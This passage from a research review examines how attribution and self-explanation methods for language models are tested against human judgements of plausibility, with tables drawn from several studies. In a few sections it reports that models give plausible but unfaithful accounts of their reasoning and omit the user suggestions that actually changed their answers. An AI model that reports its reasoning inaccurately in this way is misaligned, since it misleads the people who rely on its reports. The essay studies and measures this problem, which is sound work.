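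Greedy rationalization had the highest F1, 0.24, against 0.16 for the next best method. Its intersection-over-union was 0.40, against 0.32 for averaged attention. F1 is lower than intersection-over-union here, but for any single pair of sets it is at least as high, so the two averages must combine the words in different ways. When the researchers compared only the top-ranked German word, averaged attention was slightly ahead, with 66% correct against 64%.

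Alignment is a clear task, and annotators can do it for nearly every word without knowing anything about the model. But alignments leave out evidence in the translation itself. Suppose a model writes "United" and then "States". The alignment links "States" to the German "Staaten", although "United" may have been enough to predict it. A rationale in this test can include earlier English words, but the scoring ignores them. Alignment also makes sense only if the output restates the input, which most answers from a chat model do not.

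### Does the document support the answer?

Many question-answering systems retrieve documents and then have a language model answer from them. Users want to know which document an answer comes from, and researchers have collected human labels for this.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to this setting under the name MIRAGE. MIRAGE treats the retrieved documents as the context, links tokens of the answer to tokens in those documents, and cites the documents that contain the linked tokens.

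The labels came from XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators saw a question, one document and a model's one-sentence answer, and judged whether the document supported the answer. Explanations of a model are only useful for text the model writes, so Qi and colleagues reran the model and kept the 1,144 of 4,720 test cases where it reproduced the stored answer.

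The table compares MIRAGE with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. It shows the share of cases in which each method agreed with the annotators, averaged over the five languages.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| MIRAGE, cut-off fitted to 142 labeled cases | 86.7% |
| Entailment model, with machine translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, cut-off from the answer's own scores | 83.4% |
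| Entailment model, without translation | 68.0% |

The MIRAGE figures are for a version that keeps the top 5% of document tokens. Keeping the top three tokens instead lowered agreement to 84.8% with the fitted cut-off and 79.0% without it.

The 83% figure is hard to judge because the comparison includes no method that always gives the more common answer, and one label may well be much more common than the other. Without translation, the entailment model agreed with annotators on only 33.8% of the Bengali cases, so reversing all its answers would have given 66.2%.

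The labels also cover whole documents, while MIRAGE links individual words. If MIRAGE links the year "1932" in an answer to an unrelated word in the right document, it gets the same credit as if it had found the year itself. High agreement with the labels is therefore not evidence that the word-level links are plausible.

A document can also support an answer that the model got from somewhere else. If two documents contain the answer, annotators should accept both, even if the model relied on only one. If the model learned the answer in training, it may have used neither, and a method that correctly reported this would lose points. The labels suit a user who wants to check an answer, but they don't show why the model wrote it.

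### When an entailment model replaces the annotator

Each answer in XOR-AttriQA is a single sentence. In 2024, it was the only open dataset Qi and colleagues knew of that had human labels for retrieval-based answers from a publicly available model. For longer answers, they used ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Zephyr and LLaMA 2, each with 7 billion parameters, answered every question from five documents. The prompt asked them to cite the documents as they wrote, which is called self-citation. The researchers then removed these citations and had MIRAGE add its own to the same text.

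Nobody had labeled these answers, so an entailment model scored them by checking whether the cited documents supported each sentence. Precision falls when a method cites documents that do not support the sentence, and recall falls when it leaves out ones that do.

| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
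| LLaMA 2 | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE had much higher recall for both models, probably in large part because it cites more often. In a preliminary analysis, 54.5% of Zephyr's sentences and 62.4% of LLaMA 2's lacked a proper citation, and such sentences score zero. For LLaMA 2, most of the gain disappears when precision is also counted.

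The entailment model also makes mistakes. In one example, a user asked how the bar code on a library book sets off an alarm. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. According to one document, a code can stop a siren after someone has set it off by accident. The entailment model labeled this document as support, probably because the two passages share so many words. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues consider correct, but this counts as a miss in the scoring. When Zephyr answered again and wrote that the code can cancel the alarm, MIRAGE cited the document.

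So the ELI5 scores measure agreement with a program that itself agreed with people on 84.2% of the short answers, and only after translation. Qi and colleagues expected the program to do well on ELI5, which is in English and covers general knowledge, as the model's training data does, but they had no human labels to check this.

### Evidence marked by GPT-4o and GPT-5

Language models can also mark the evidence word by word. Pramanik and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 passages for HETA, their attribution method. Each passage joins part of a story summary to a short science text that contains the answer to a question. A reader might get a few sentences about a woman returning to her village, then a sentence saying that photosynthesis takes place mainly in the leaves, then a question about where it happens.

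The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to "Mark all tokens in the second segment necessary to correctly answer the question" and kept only the tokens that both models marked. A caption in the paper wrongly describes these tokens as human-annotated. To check them, two experts labeled 200 of the passages by hand. About 93% of the kept tokens matched the experts' labels, and the kept tokens included about 88% of those the experts had marked.

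The labels are therefore close to what people would mark given the same instruction. But the instruction is a reading comprehension task, while the explanation is about the first token of the model's answer. The two match well if the model starts with "leaves", but if it starts with "The" or "Photosynthesis", the annotators have marked the evidence for a later word. The paper also shows how to extend HETA to several output tokens by adding up the scores for each, but the benchmark tests only the first.

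The benchmark's own metric, Dependent Sentence Attribution, is the attribution on labeled science words minus the attribution on the story:

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in \text{labeled}} a_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{story}} a_j$$

The researchers first rescale the scores to add up to one over the whole passage. If a method then puts 0.6 on the labeled words, 0.3 on the story and 0.1 on other science words, its overall score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Overall scores range from −1 to 1, the best score, which a method gets by putting everything on the labeled words.

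The reported averages for HETA, which range from 4.25 to 5.10 across four models, do not fit this formula. HETA's scores are never negative and add up to one, so its average cannot be above 1. Only a method with negative scores could exceed 1, for example by scoring 3 on the labeled words and −2 on the story, which gives 3 − (−2) = 5. The researchers must have used a different formula or a scaling that neither description of the metric mentions. If they multiplied every method's result by the same number, the ranking still holds. If the scaling differed between methods, the gap between HETA and the next best method, which scored 3.35 to 3.78, means little.

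The paper also reports an ordinary F1 against the same labels, which avoids this problem. In one test, the full version of HETA had an F1 of 0.89, almost as high as the 0.91 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Agreement with other programs

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026) tests plausibility on longer outputs, but without human labels. Models wrote short biographies from lists of facts taken from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and the researchers trained a small network to pick the facts that influenced each sentence. They called the network's choices plausible if those choices agreed with the ones made by other methods, including string matching and several language models asked to score the facts. They argued that open-ended text has no standard attributions to compare with, and that human annotations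 often reflect how people think rather than how the model works.

That argument is a reason to doubt human labels as a test of faithfulness. Plausibility is about how people think, so the argument doesn't justify replacing human labels when testing it.

The language models' ratings also differed. The researchers used a fairly generous rule, counting a match if one rater's top fact was among the other's two highest score levels. Gemma, Llama and Mistral, three open models, matched one another in 64% to 81% of cases. Gemini matched them in only 44% to 48%, depending on the pair and on which rater was the reference. The trained network scored 59% against Gemini and 43% against Gemma, so its plausibility score depends on the rater.

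String matching, which looks for facts whose words reappear in the sentence, works well as a reference for this task because the models had to use only the facts on the list. When Llama received only the facts chosen by string matching, a biography sentence kept 92% of the log-probability it had gained from the full list. Without those facts, it kept 20%. For the trained network's choices, the corresponding figures were 66% and 53%. String matching can therefore find evidence that matters to the model when facts are copied, but it would fail when the model inferred something, such as someone's age from two dates.

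The agreement tables need some caution, though, because they appear to contain a scoring error. They show string matching agreeing perfectly with all six methods that use a model's probabilities or internal values, but those six often disagree with one another, and one pair matches only about 12% of the time.

### Asking people to compare explanations

A researcher can show people finished explanations and ask which is better, instead of having them mark evidence. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for summaries of news articles. Its framework, MExGen, explains the whole summary rather than one token. It removes sentences from the article and measures how much the summary changes, then divides the most important sentences into phrases and repeats the process.

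One way to measure the change is the drop in the log-probability of the original summary. Another is to have the model write a new summary and compute its similarity to the original, which also works for models that return only text. The researchers also tried different rules for choosing which pieces to remove together, including C-LIME and L-SHAP.

In an online survey, 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company saw articles drawn from a set of ten, with colours showing the scores. For each pair of explanations, they said which better explained how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred. Participants chose the version based on text similarity more often on both questions, by 57% to 35% for explaining the summary and 64% to 31% for preference. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP on both, although the two had done almost equally well in deletion tests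 on the same model and dataset (13.6 and 13.8, where higher is better).

These judgements cover the whole output, and nobody has to decide in advance which words are correct. But they measure plausibility only as how convincing an explanation is, and participants had little to judge by besides the match between the highlighted text and the summary. In the paper's example, the highlighted phrases include "further skeletal remains", which the summary nearly repeats, and "M54", which it turns into "motorway". A reader can see that both fit without knowing what the model did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also recommend the log-probability version when a model's probabilities are available, because it did well in deletion tests however they measured the change, but participants liked that version less.

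Such votes are also hard to reuse. Someone with a new method can score it against the 107 Lambada rationales in minutes but would have to recruit new participants to repeat the survey.

### Planted evidence and planted distractors

Researchers can do without annotators by controlling what is in the prompt. In needle-in-a-haystack tasks, they insert the answer at a known position. They can also insert irrelevant text, so that an explanation is wrong if it points to that text.

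Vafa and colleagues wrote templates around word pairs such as countries and capitals. One begins "When my flight landed in Japan", continues with a remark about a dream, and ends "I was staying in the capital,". GPT-2 should continue with "Tokyo". "Japan" is the cue, and the dream is a distractor. The researchers kept only examples where GPT-2 gave the right word both with and without the distractor, which confirmed that the distractor was not needed for the prediction.

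| Method | Average tokens selected | Includes the cue | Includes no distractor words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 100% | 43% |
| Attention, average of all layers | 14.5 | 100% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 99% | 13% |
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Gradient × input | 38.0 | 99% | 1% |

Checking only for the cue would not distinguish the methods, because every method nearly always includes it. The methods differ in their inclusion of distractors. Still, 57% of the greedy rationales contain at least one distractor word. Some of these words may be real mistakes, while others may be common words like "the" that help GPT-2 process a text with most of its words missing, even though it does not need them when the text is complete.

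The researchers extended the idea to every word of a generated text. They had a model translate German sentences one at a time, then joined unrelated pairs of sentences into one input and their translations into one output. A rationale for a word in one translation should not include anything from the other sentence or its translation. Greedy rationales averaged 0.12 source tokens from the wrong sentence, against 0.40 for the gradient norm and 6.25 for gradient × input. But 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one such token, compared with 6% for the gradient norm, so which of these two methods is better depends on whether one counts tokens or rationales.

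For longer outputs, this test has the advantages of covering every generated token, using the model's own text and needing no annotator. It could work for other tasks, too. For example, a researcher could have a model summarise two articles separately and then explain both summaries with the two articles in one prompt.

But it only shows where the evidence is not, so an explanation can stay within the correct sentence and still pick the wrong words. The model produced each translation from one sentence alone, so it didn't need the other sentence, but it may still use that sentence when both are present. For example, a sentence about rivers could make "bank" more likely in the translation of the sentence next to it.

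The HETA benchmark combines both kinds of evidence, a story planted as a distractor and labels that mark the answer. Half of its metric could therefore be computed without the labels.

### How much do annotators agree?

People often mark different words for the same output, which limits how well any method can score. Vafa and colleagues had a second set of annotators label 15% of the Lambada passages (about 16) and measured an agreement (kappa) of 0.63, near the bottom of the range that DeYoung and colleagues found for classification.

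We can convert this figure into an F1. Suppose a passage has 80 words and two people's six-word rationales share four words. They disagree about four of the 80 words, so they agree on 95%. Chance agreement would be 86%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.64. The F1 between the two rationales is 4/6, or 0.67. A score of about 0.67 is therefore a realistic target for a method on this data, and the greedy method's 0.35 is about half of that.

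Both numbers are somewhat too high. The instructions required every selector to rank the word before the missing one first, so any two human rationales share at least that word. Greedy rationalization always starts with the corresponding token, so its rationales share it too.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.89 on the science passages, which is higher than any of these human figures. The numbers are not comparable, because finding the answer in a short science text is easier than guessing the end of a story. Two models from one company may also make the same mistakes, so they could agree on wrong labels. The check against human experts is better evidence of the labels' quality than the kappa.

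### Several good rationales for one output

Annotators sometimes disagree because of carelessness or unclear instructions, but they can also disagree when they are all right. In "Ana grew up in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, so she speaks fluent", either "Lisbon" or "Portugal" is a good reason to expect "Portuguese" next. If an annotator marks only "Portugal" and a method selects only "Lisbon", the F1 is zero. Vafa and colleagues note that their definition can also have several solutions for the model, though they need only one. Two sets of tokens of the same size may each be sufficient, and an exact search could return either.

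The usual ways of combining annotations work badly when either of two words would be enough evidence. If one annotator marks "Lisbon" and another marks "Portugal", keeping only the words both marked, as the HETA benchmark does, leaves no label. Keeping every word that either marked means that a method that selects just one of the two gets a recall of only 0.5.

A better rule is to store each person's rationale separately and score a method against the one it matches best. Each extra rationale gives the method another chance to match, so the evaluator must score the random baseline the same way. The evaluator could also reuse the second half of the guessing game, showing the method's selected words to a new predictor and recording whether that person can guess the next word. "Lisbon" and "Portugal" would then both pass, with no fixed label. The drawback is that every explanation requires a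 person who has not read the passage.

With longer outputs, annotators may also disagree because they explain different aspects of the same sentence. In one example from *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and ended with "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, the trained network assigned 0.82 of the total score to this instruction, while GPT-4o mini assigned it zero and assigned 0.70 to the question.

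Both choices are reasonable, because the instruction explains why the sentence is so simple and the question explains what it is about. A foil would separate the two, as it does for single words. An annotator could mark the evidence for choosing this sentence over a more technical one with the same content, and then for choosing it over an equally simple one on another subject. That doubles the work for each sentence, but a method that finds the instruction would no longer lose points because the annotator was thinking about the subject.

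## What agreement with people shows about the model

Even when every annotator accepts the labels, an agreement score depends on both which words the model used and whether the attribution method reported them correctly. Suppose a model continues "The report about the painter" with "has". People would mark "report" as the reason. The model may have used "report", or it may have matched the verb to the nearest noun, which works here because "painter" is also singular.

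| | The method reports the model's evidence correctly | The method reports it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The model used "report" | "report" ranks first, high agreement | another word ranks first, low agreement |
| The model used "painter" | "painter" ranks first, low agreement | "report" may rank first, high agreement |

An explanation that ranks "painter" first gets the same low score whether the model has learned a bad rule and the method has exposed it, or the model used the subject and the method favours nearby words. Palikhe and colleagues, citing earlier work, also warn that an explanation that looks unreasonable may point to a flaw in either the model or the explanation method.

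The bottom right case is harder to notice. The verb is correct and the explanation highlights the subject, but the model will fail when the two nouns differ in number. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an extreme example from image recognition. An edge detector outlines the objects in a picture, which can look like a sensible explanation, but the outline is unrelated to how the model made its prediction.

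### Different models, same score

A little arithmetic shows how much the score leaves open. Suppose the model used the human cue in a share $u$ of cases, and the method is right about whether it did so in a share $r$ of cases. If the method's errors are independent of what the model used, and it marks the human cue whenever it is wrong about a model that used something else, then

$$\text{agreement} = ur + (1-u)(1-r)$$

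With $u = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Swapping the two values also gives 0.74, so we cannot tell from the score whether we have a better model with a worse method or a worse model with a better method. A model that used the human cue only 10% of the time, with a method that was right only 20% of the time, would also score 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, ran into this problem when they developed Integrated Gradients. One existing test measured how much of an explanation fell inside a box that people had drawn around an object. In a picture of a butterfly on a leaf, their method also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the model recognise the butterfly. They could not think of an empirical test that could separate errors by the model, errors by the method and the side effects of altering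 the input.

They turned to axioms instead. One axiom requires a feature to get a non-zero score if changing only that feature from its baseline value changes the prediction. Plain gradients fail this. Axioms can rule out some bad methods, but more than one method can satisfy them, and they do not show whether a particular model used "report" or "painter".

### Errors over many steps

Both kinds of error add up in longer outputs. Suppose an answer depends on 20 steps, and the model uses the expected evidence at 95% of steps. If the steps are independent, it uses the expected evidence at all 20 in only 36% of responses. If the method also reports 95% of steps correctly, only 13% of responses are free of both kinds of error. An annotator who finds the final explanation implausible is unlikely to guess which step was wrong.

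Real errors are not independent, and they can compound. Once a translation model has written "cravate" for "tie break", later words may follow from that mistake, and labels made for a correct translation would then no longer mark good evidence for those words. Attribution errors spread similarly. If 80% of the attribution for an answer goes through one reasoning token, a wrong explanation of that token misplaces most of the credit assigned to the prompt. Huang and Chan (2026) note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that noise in gradient-based scores can accumulate across generation steps.

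Averaging over steps reduces random noise but not a bias present at every step. If an explanation method always favours the preceding token, its explanations will look implausible throughout a text, even if the model relied on good evidence.

### Changing the evidence

An evaluator can find out which row of the table applies by changing the evidence and seeing how the model responds. Here are made-up probabilities of "has" for two models.

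| Text before the verb | Model that uses the subject | Model that uses the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The report about the painter | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The reports about the painter | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The report about the painters | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The two models look identical on the original sentence, but either change distinguishes them. If changing "report" affects the prediction but the method gave the word a low score, the method is probably wrong. If the change has no effect but the method ranked "report" first, the high agreement was misleading. Ding and Koehn's reversed pass rule partly addresses this problem, but only where the model makes a mistake. An intervention also works on correct predictions, so it makes sense to include one with every agreement score.

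Suitable replacements are rarely this easy to find outside grammar. Replacing "report" with "reports" produces another normal sentence, but a clause that supports a paragraph of reasoning may have no such replacement. Deleting the clause is a poor substitute because, as with erasure methods, it can leave an unfamiliar gap, and the same evidence may remain elsewhere in the text.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe further difficulties with large models. A model may still predict a sentiment after all the words that express one are removed, because it relies on prior knowledge. Removing a comma can unexpectedly change the output, and the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. They conclude that existing tests of this kind do not suit explanations that models write about themselves, though most of their objections also apply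 to attribution scores.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. An evaluator can compare the effect of removing the cue with the effect of removing irrelevant passages of the same length, which shows how much the output changes after any deletion. Recomputing the probability of a fixed output avoids the randomness of sampling, and repeated sampling at least measures it. If the model could produce the answer without the information in the prompt, a test that finds no effect is correct, and no set of prompt words explains the answer well.

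### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, token by token

Two standard measures turn such interventions into scores for a rationale. Comprehensiveness is the loss in probability when the rationale is missing, and sufficiency is the loss when only the rationale remains. For a generated token $y_t$, a prompt $X$ and a rationale $R$ within the prompt,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_t = p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid X \setminus R,\, y_{<t})$$

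$$\text{sufficiency}_t = p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid R,\, y_{<t})$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, under this definition, sufficiency near zero. Averaging over generation steps gives a score for a whole text.

The earlier output $y_{<t}$ complicates both measures. After "Himal", a model will write "ayas" even if the prompt is empty, so any rationale is sufficient and none is comprehensive. One solution is to divide by the effect of removing the whole prompt, to show how much of that effect the rationale accounts for. This works badly when that effect is close to zero.

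An evaluator can also apply the measures to the words that people marked. If removing those words barely changes the model's prediction, and the model cannot make the prediction from them alone, then one should expect an accurate explanation method to have low agreement with people.

Removing words completely requires a cut-off. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed soft versions that use the scores directly. If a word has a score of 0.7, the soft sufficiency test keeps its embedding with a probability of 70% and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The comprehensiveness test does the opposite and removes the word with a probability of 70%. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after such a change, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The two scores, for which higher is now better, are

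$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Huang and Chan found that soft sufficiency favours methods that give high scores to many words, because these methods keep more of the text. They measured this on film reviews with a Llama model.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
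|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except the paper's own, Grad-ELLM. The random scores contain no information about the model, but they kept four times as many words as the gradient methods.

Huang and Chan correct for this by making every method keep the same expected share of the text. They raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of $s_i^{\alpha}$ over the text equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 1.64 of four words on average. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ changes them to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which keep 2.4 words on average, without changing their order of importance. The evaluation repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and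 summarises the results as the area under a curve. For open-ended text, it scores every fifth generated token and averages the scores.

With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency across five datasets for both models Huang and Chan tested, but no method was clearly best. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text, possibly because the models needed a lot of context or because the methods ranked the most important words in the wrong order.

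At each step, Grad-ELLM combines how much attention a token gets with how strongly that token's information raises the logit of the next token. It had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but this lead does not come from generated text. On the two open-ended datasets, story questions and biographies, another method did better in all four comparisons. With one model, Grad-ELLM beat random scores on the stories by only 0.001. Its largest advantage was on yes-or-no questions, where it averaged 2.398 with one model. A score above 1 means that removing the marked words changed the prediction more than removing everything did, so this advantage is hard to interpret.

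Huang and Chan did not test plausibility, which they call inherently subjective. Their result still matters when an evaluator pairs agreement with people with an uncorrected soft score, because a method could then seem faithful just because it tends to mark many words.

### When the model writes its own explanation

Models can also explain their own outputs in words, and people usually find these explanations convincing. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argued in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training makes this likely, because models learn from text written by people and are then rewarded for responses that human raters find coherent. Neither stage rewards an explanation for describing what the model did.

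The main example in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* is an imagined medical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The explanation given to the physician cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the model actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. Like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the physician has no reason to be suspicious. This is the bottom right case again, with a paragraph in place of highlighted words. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but later work has tried to.

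Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the prompt words that drove a model's answer with those that drove its explanation. They had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. An attribution method ranked the prompt words by their contribution to the answer, and again by their contribution to each explanation. An explanation's self-consistency is the correlation between the two rankings. In one example, the word "sails" in the question strongly influenced the answer, "windy". The best explanation described wind filling the sails and had a correlation of 0.25, while the worst digressed to calm seas and had a correlation of 0.08.

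They then trained the models to prefer the most consistent of the five explanations over the least consistent. On one set of commonsense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, this raised the larger model's average correlation from 0.182 to 0.206, while training only on the most consistent explanations lowered it to 0.107. Accuracy changed little in either case.

These gains mostly disappeared when measured with a different attribution method. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures its own notion of importance. They also report that the same explanation ranked as most consistent under both LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients in about 20% of cases. They call this moderate agreement, but with five explanations to choose from, two random rankings would agree just as often. A low self-consistency score may therefore reflect the attribution method as much as the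 model.

The measure also does not check the content of the explanation. A model could rely on "sails" while writing a sentence that gives a different cause, and the correlation could still be high.

Human ratings did not show any of this. Three annotators rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. Nearly every explanation got the top mark, so the ratings could not distinguish the more consistent explanations from the rest.

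### Teaching a model to name what it used

A more direct test is whether a model can tell that a piece of information changed its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with added information, such as a user's suggested answer. Then they removed the suggestion and sampled four more answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four tries without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer when the suggestion was present, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

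Each model had to end its response with a line naming what it had relied on. The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of influential suggestions the model credited and the share of non-influential ones it left out. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50.

Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. Explanations from nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed the models' answers. GPT-5 mini's explanations credited 71% of such suggestions, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.53.

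Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the models' own responses, after correcting only the final line to match the result of the removal test. They call this method CREDIT. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on user suggestions.

| Training | Influential suggestions left out | Other suggestions wrongly credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
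| Acknowledge influence in the reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The model learned only the format from the shuffled labels, so the improvement must come from the removal test. The second row shows that a model can learn to report an influence in its reasoning, where its balanced accuracy was 0.74, and still leave it out of the answer the user reads.

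A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it also does well on these questions. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule cannot tell whether the model took its answer from the suggestion or would have given it anyway. Among answers that matched the suggestion, the rule is at chance by definition, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. A plausibility score also fails to separate agreement from use in this way. Here the intervention supplies the labels without any annotators.

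The model did not fully generalize what it learned. After training on four kinds of information, including retrieved passages and the output of tools, it still made mistakes in about one in six responses. Its score on notes in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), which were not among the four, rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its use of tools, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

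The test also concerns whole sources and short answers, so it can show that an answer depended on a user's suggestion, but not which words in the suggestion mattered or how their influence passed through a long chain of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model observes its own workings. It may have learned to judge which questions it could have answered alone, which would be enough for an accurate final line.

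### Can the explanation predict the model?

How convincing readers find an explanation may not show how useful it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness as a separate property, based on whether an explanation helps someone understand a prediction and reach a concrete goal. One such goal is predicting what the model will do next. In Yin and Neubig's 2022 study, for example, contrastive erasure earned far better ratings than plain erasure but barely improved the students' predictions.

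Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this goal to compare attributions with explanations that models wrote themselves. They built 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. A model answered both questions, and the researchers obtained an explanation for its first answer. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then tried to predict the second answer from the passage, both questions and the first answer, once with the explanation and once without it.

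Hong and Roth put the attributions into words by inserting the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of predictions that were exactly correct.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
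| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words, the unit that most plausibility tests score, barely helped. More fluent wording did not help much either. Adding the top word to the top sentence reduced the gain for all three models, although it removed no information. GPT-5-mini's output must have depended partly on how the explanation was presented.

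The reasoning that models wrote before answering was the most useful, but much of its value seems to come from the information it contains about the passage. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which practically answers the question. An explanation can therefore improve predictions by solving the task for the reader, while giving little information about the model that wrote it.

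A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, ranked the Llama explanations similarly. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the original models, and only the reasoning consistently helped in that test. They used a single dataset of short answers and no human readers, so the results may differ for people trying to predict a model's longer texts.

### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations (2024)* requires explanations to be both plausible and faithful. It argues that people cannot make sense of an implausible explanation and so cannot use it. *Unifying VXAI (2025)*, a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility among its criteria because plausible explanations are easier to accept and interpret.

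*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding (2025)* suggests that users may gain more from an explanation that fits their situation than from exact details of an algorithm. One participant in its study wanted "concrete examples, not theoretical explanations", and none asked how the algorithm worked. The paper acknowledges that fitting explanations to users can lead to invented ones. Teaching is perhaps the clearest case for doing so anyway. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model only remembered 120.

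The student, though, wants to understand factorials, not the model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* makes a similar distinction, although it accepts that a fluent rationale may help people form hypotheses or communicate a reason.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion? (2023)* makes the most detailed case against plausibility as a criterion. It argues that an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. Anyone can understand the explanation "the model matched the verb to 'painter'", and its implausibility alerts the reader to the fault. The paper's main concern is that plausible explanations of wrong predictions lead people to trust the model when they should not.

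Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a reader accepts an answer only if its explanation is plausible. With one method, explanations are plausible for 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The reader accepts 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right, the same as without explanations. With another method, explanations are plausible for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The reader accepts 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 94% are right. The second method is far more useful, but a ranking by average plausibility would put it below the first, at 68% compared with 95%.

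The paper therefore suggests using plausibility only as an intermediate step, by looking for explanations that are plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. Its objection to choosing attribution methods solely by their agreement with people is sound, and the practice is common. Of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility. The objection is weaker when agreement is used to study a model, provided that an intervention has shown the method to be reliable on that model.

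Herrewijnen and colleagues want to shift attention to whether explanations help people act. They describe the explanations that models write as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but possibly very useful as arguments for a person to examine. For example, a medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They propose measuring whether explanations make decisions more accurate and help people notice errors, but they have not run such a test.

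They also object to how researchers score plausibility. A layperson may accept an explanation full of medical terms that a doctor would recognise as nonsense, so a score should come with a description of who gave it.

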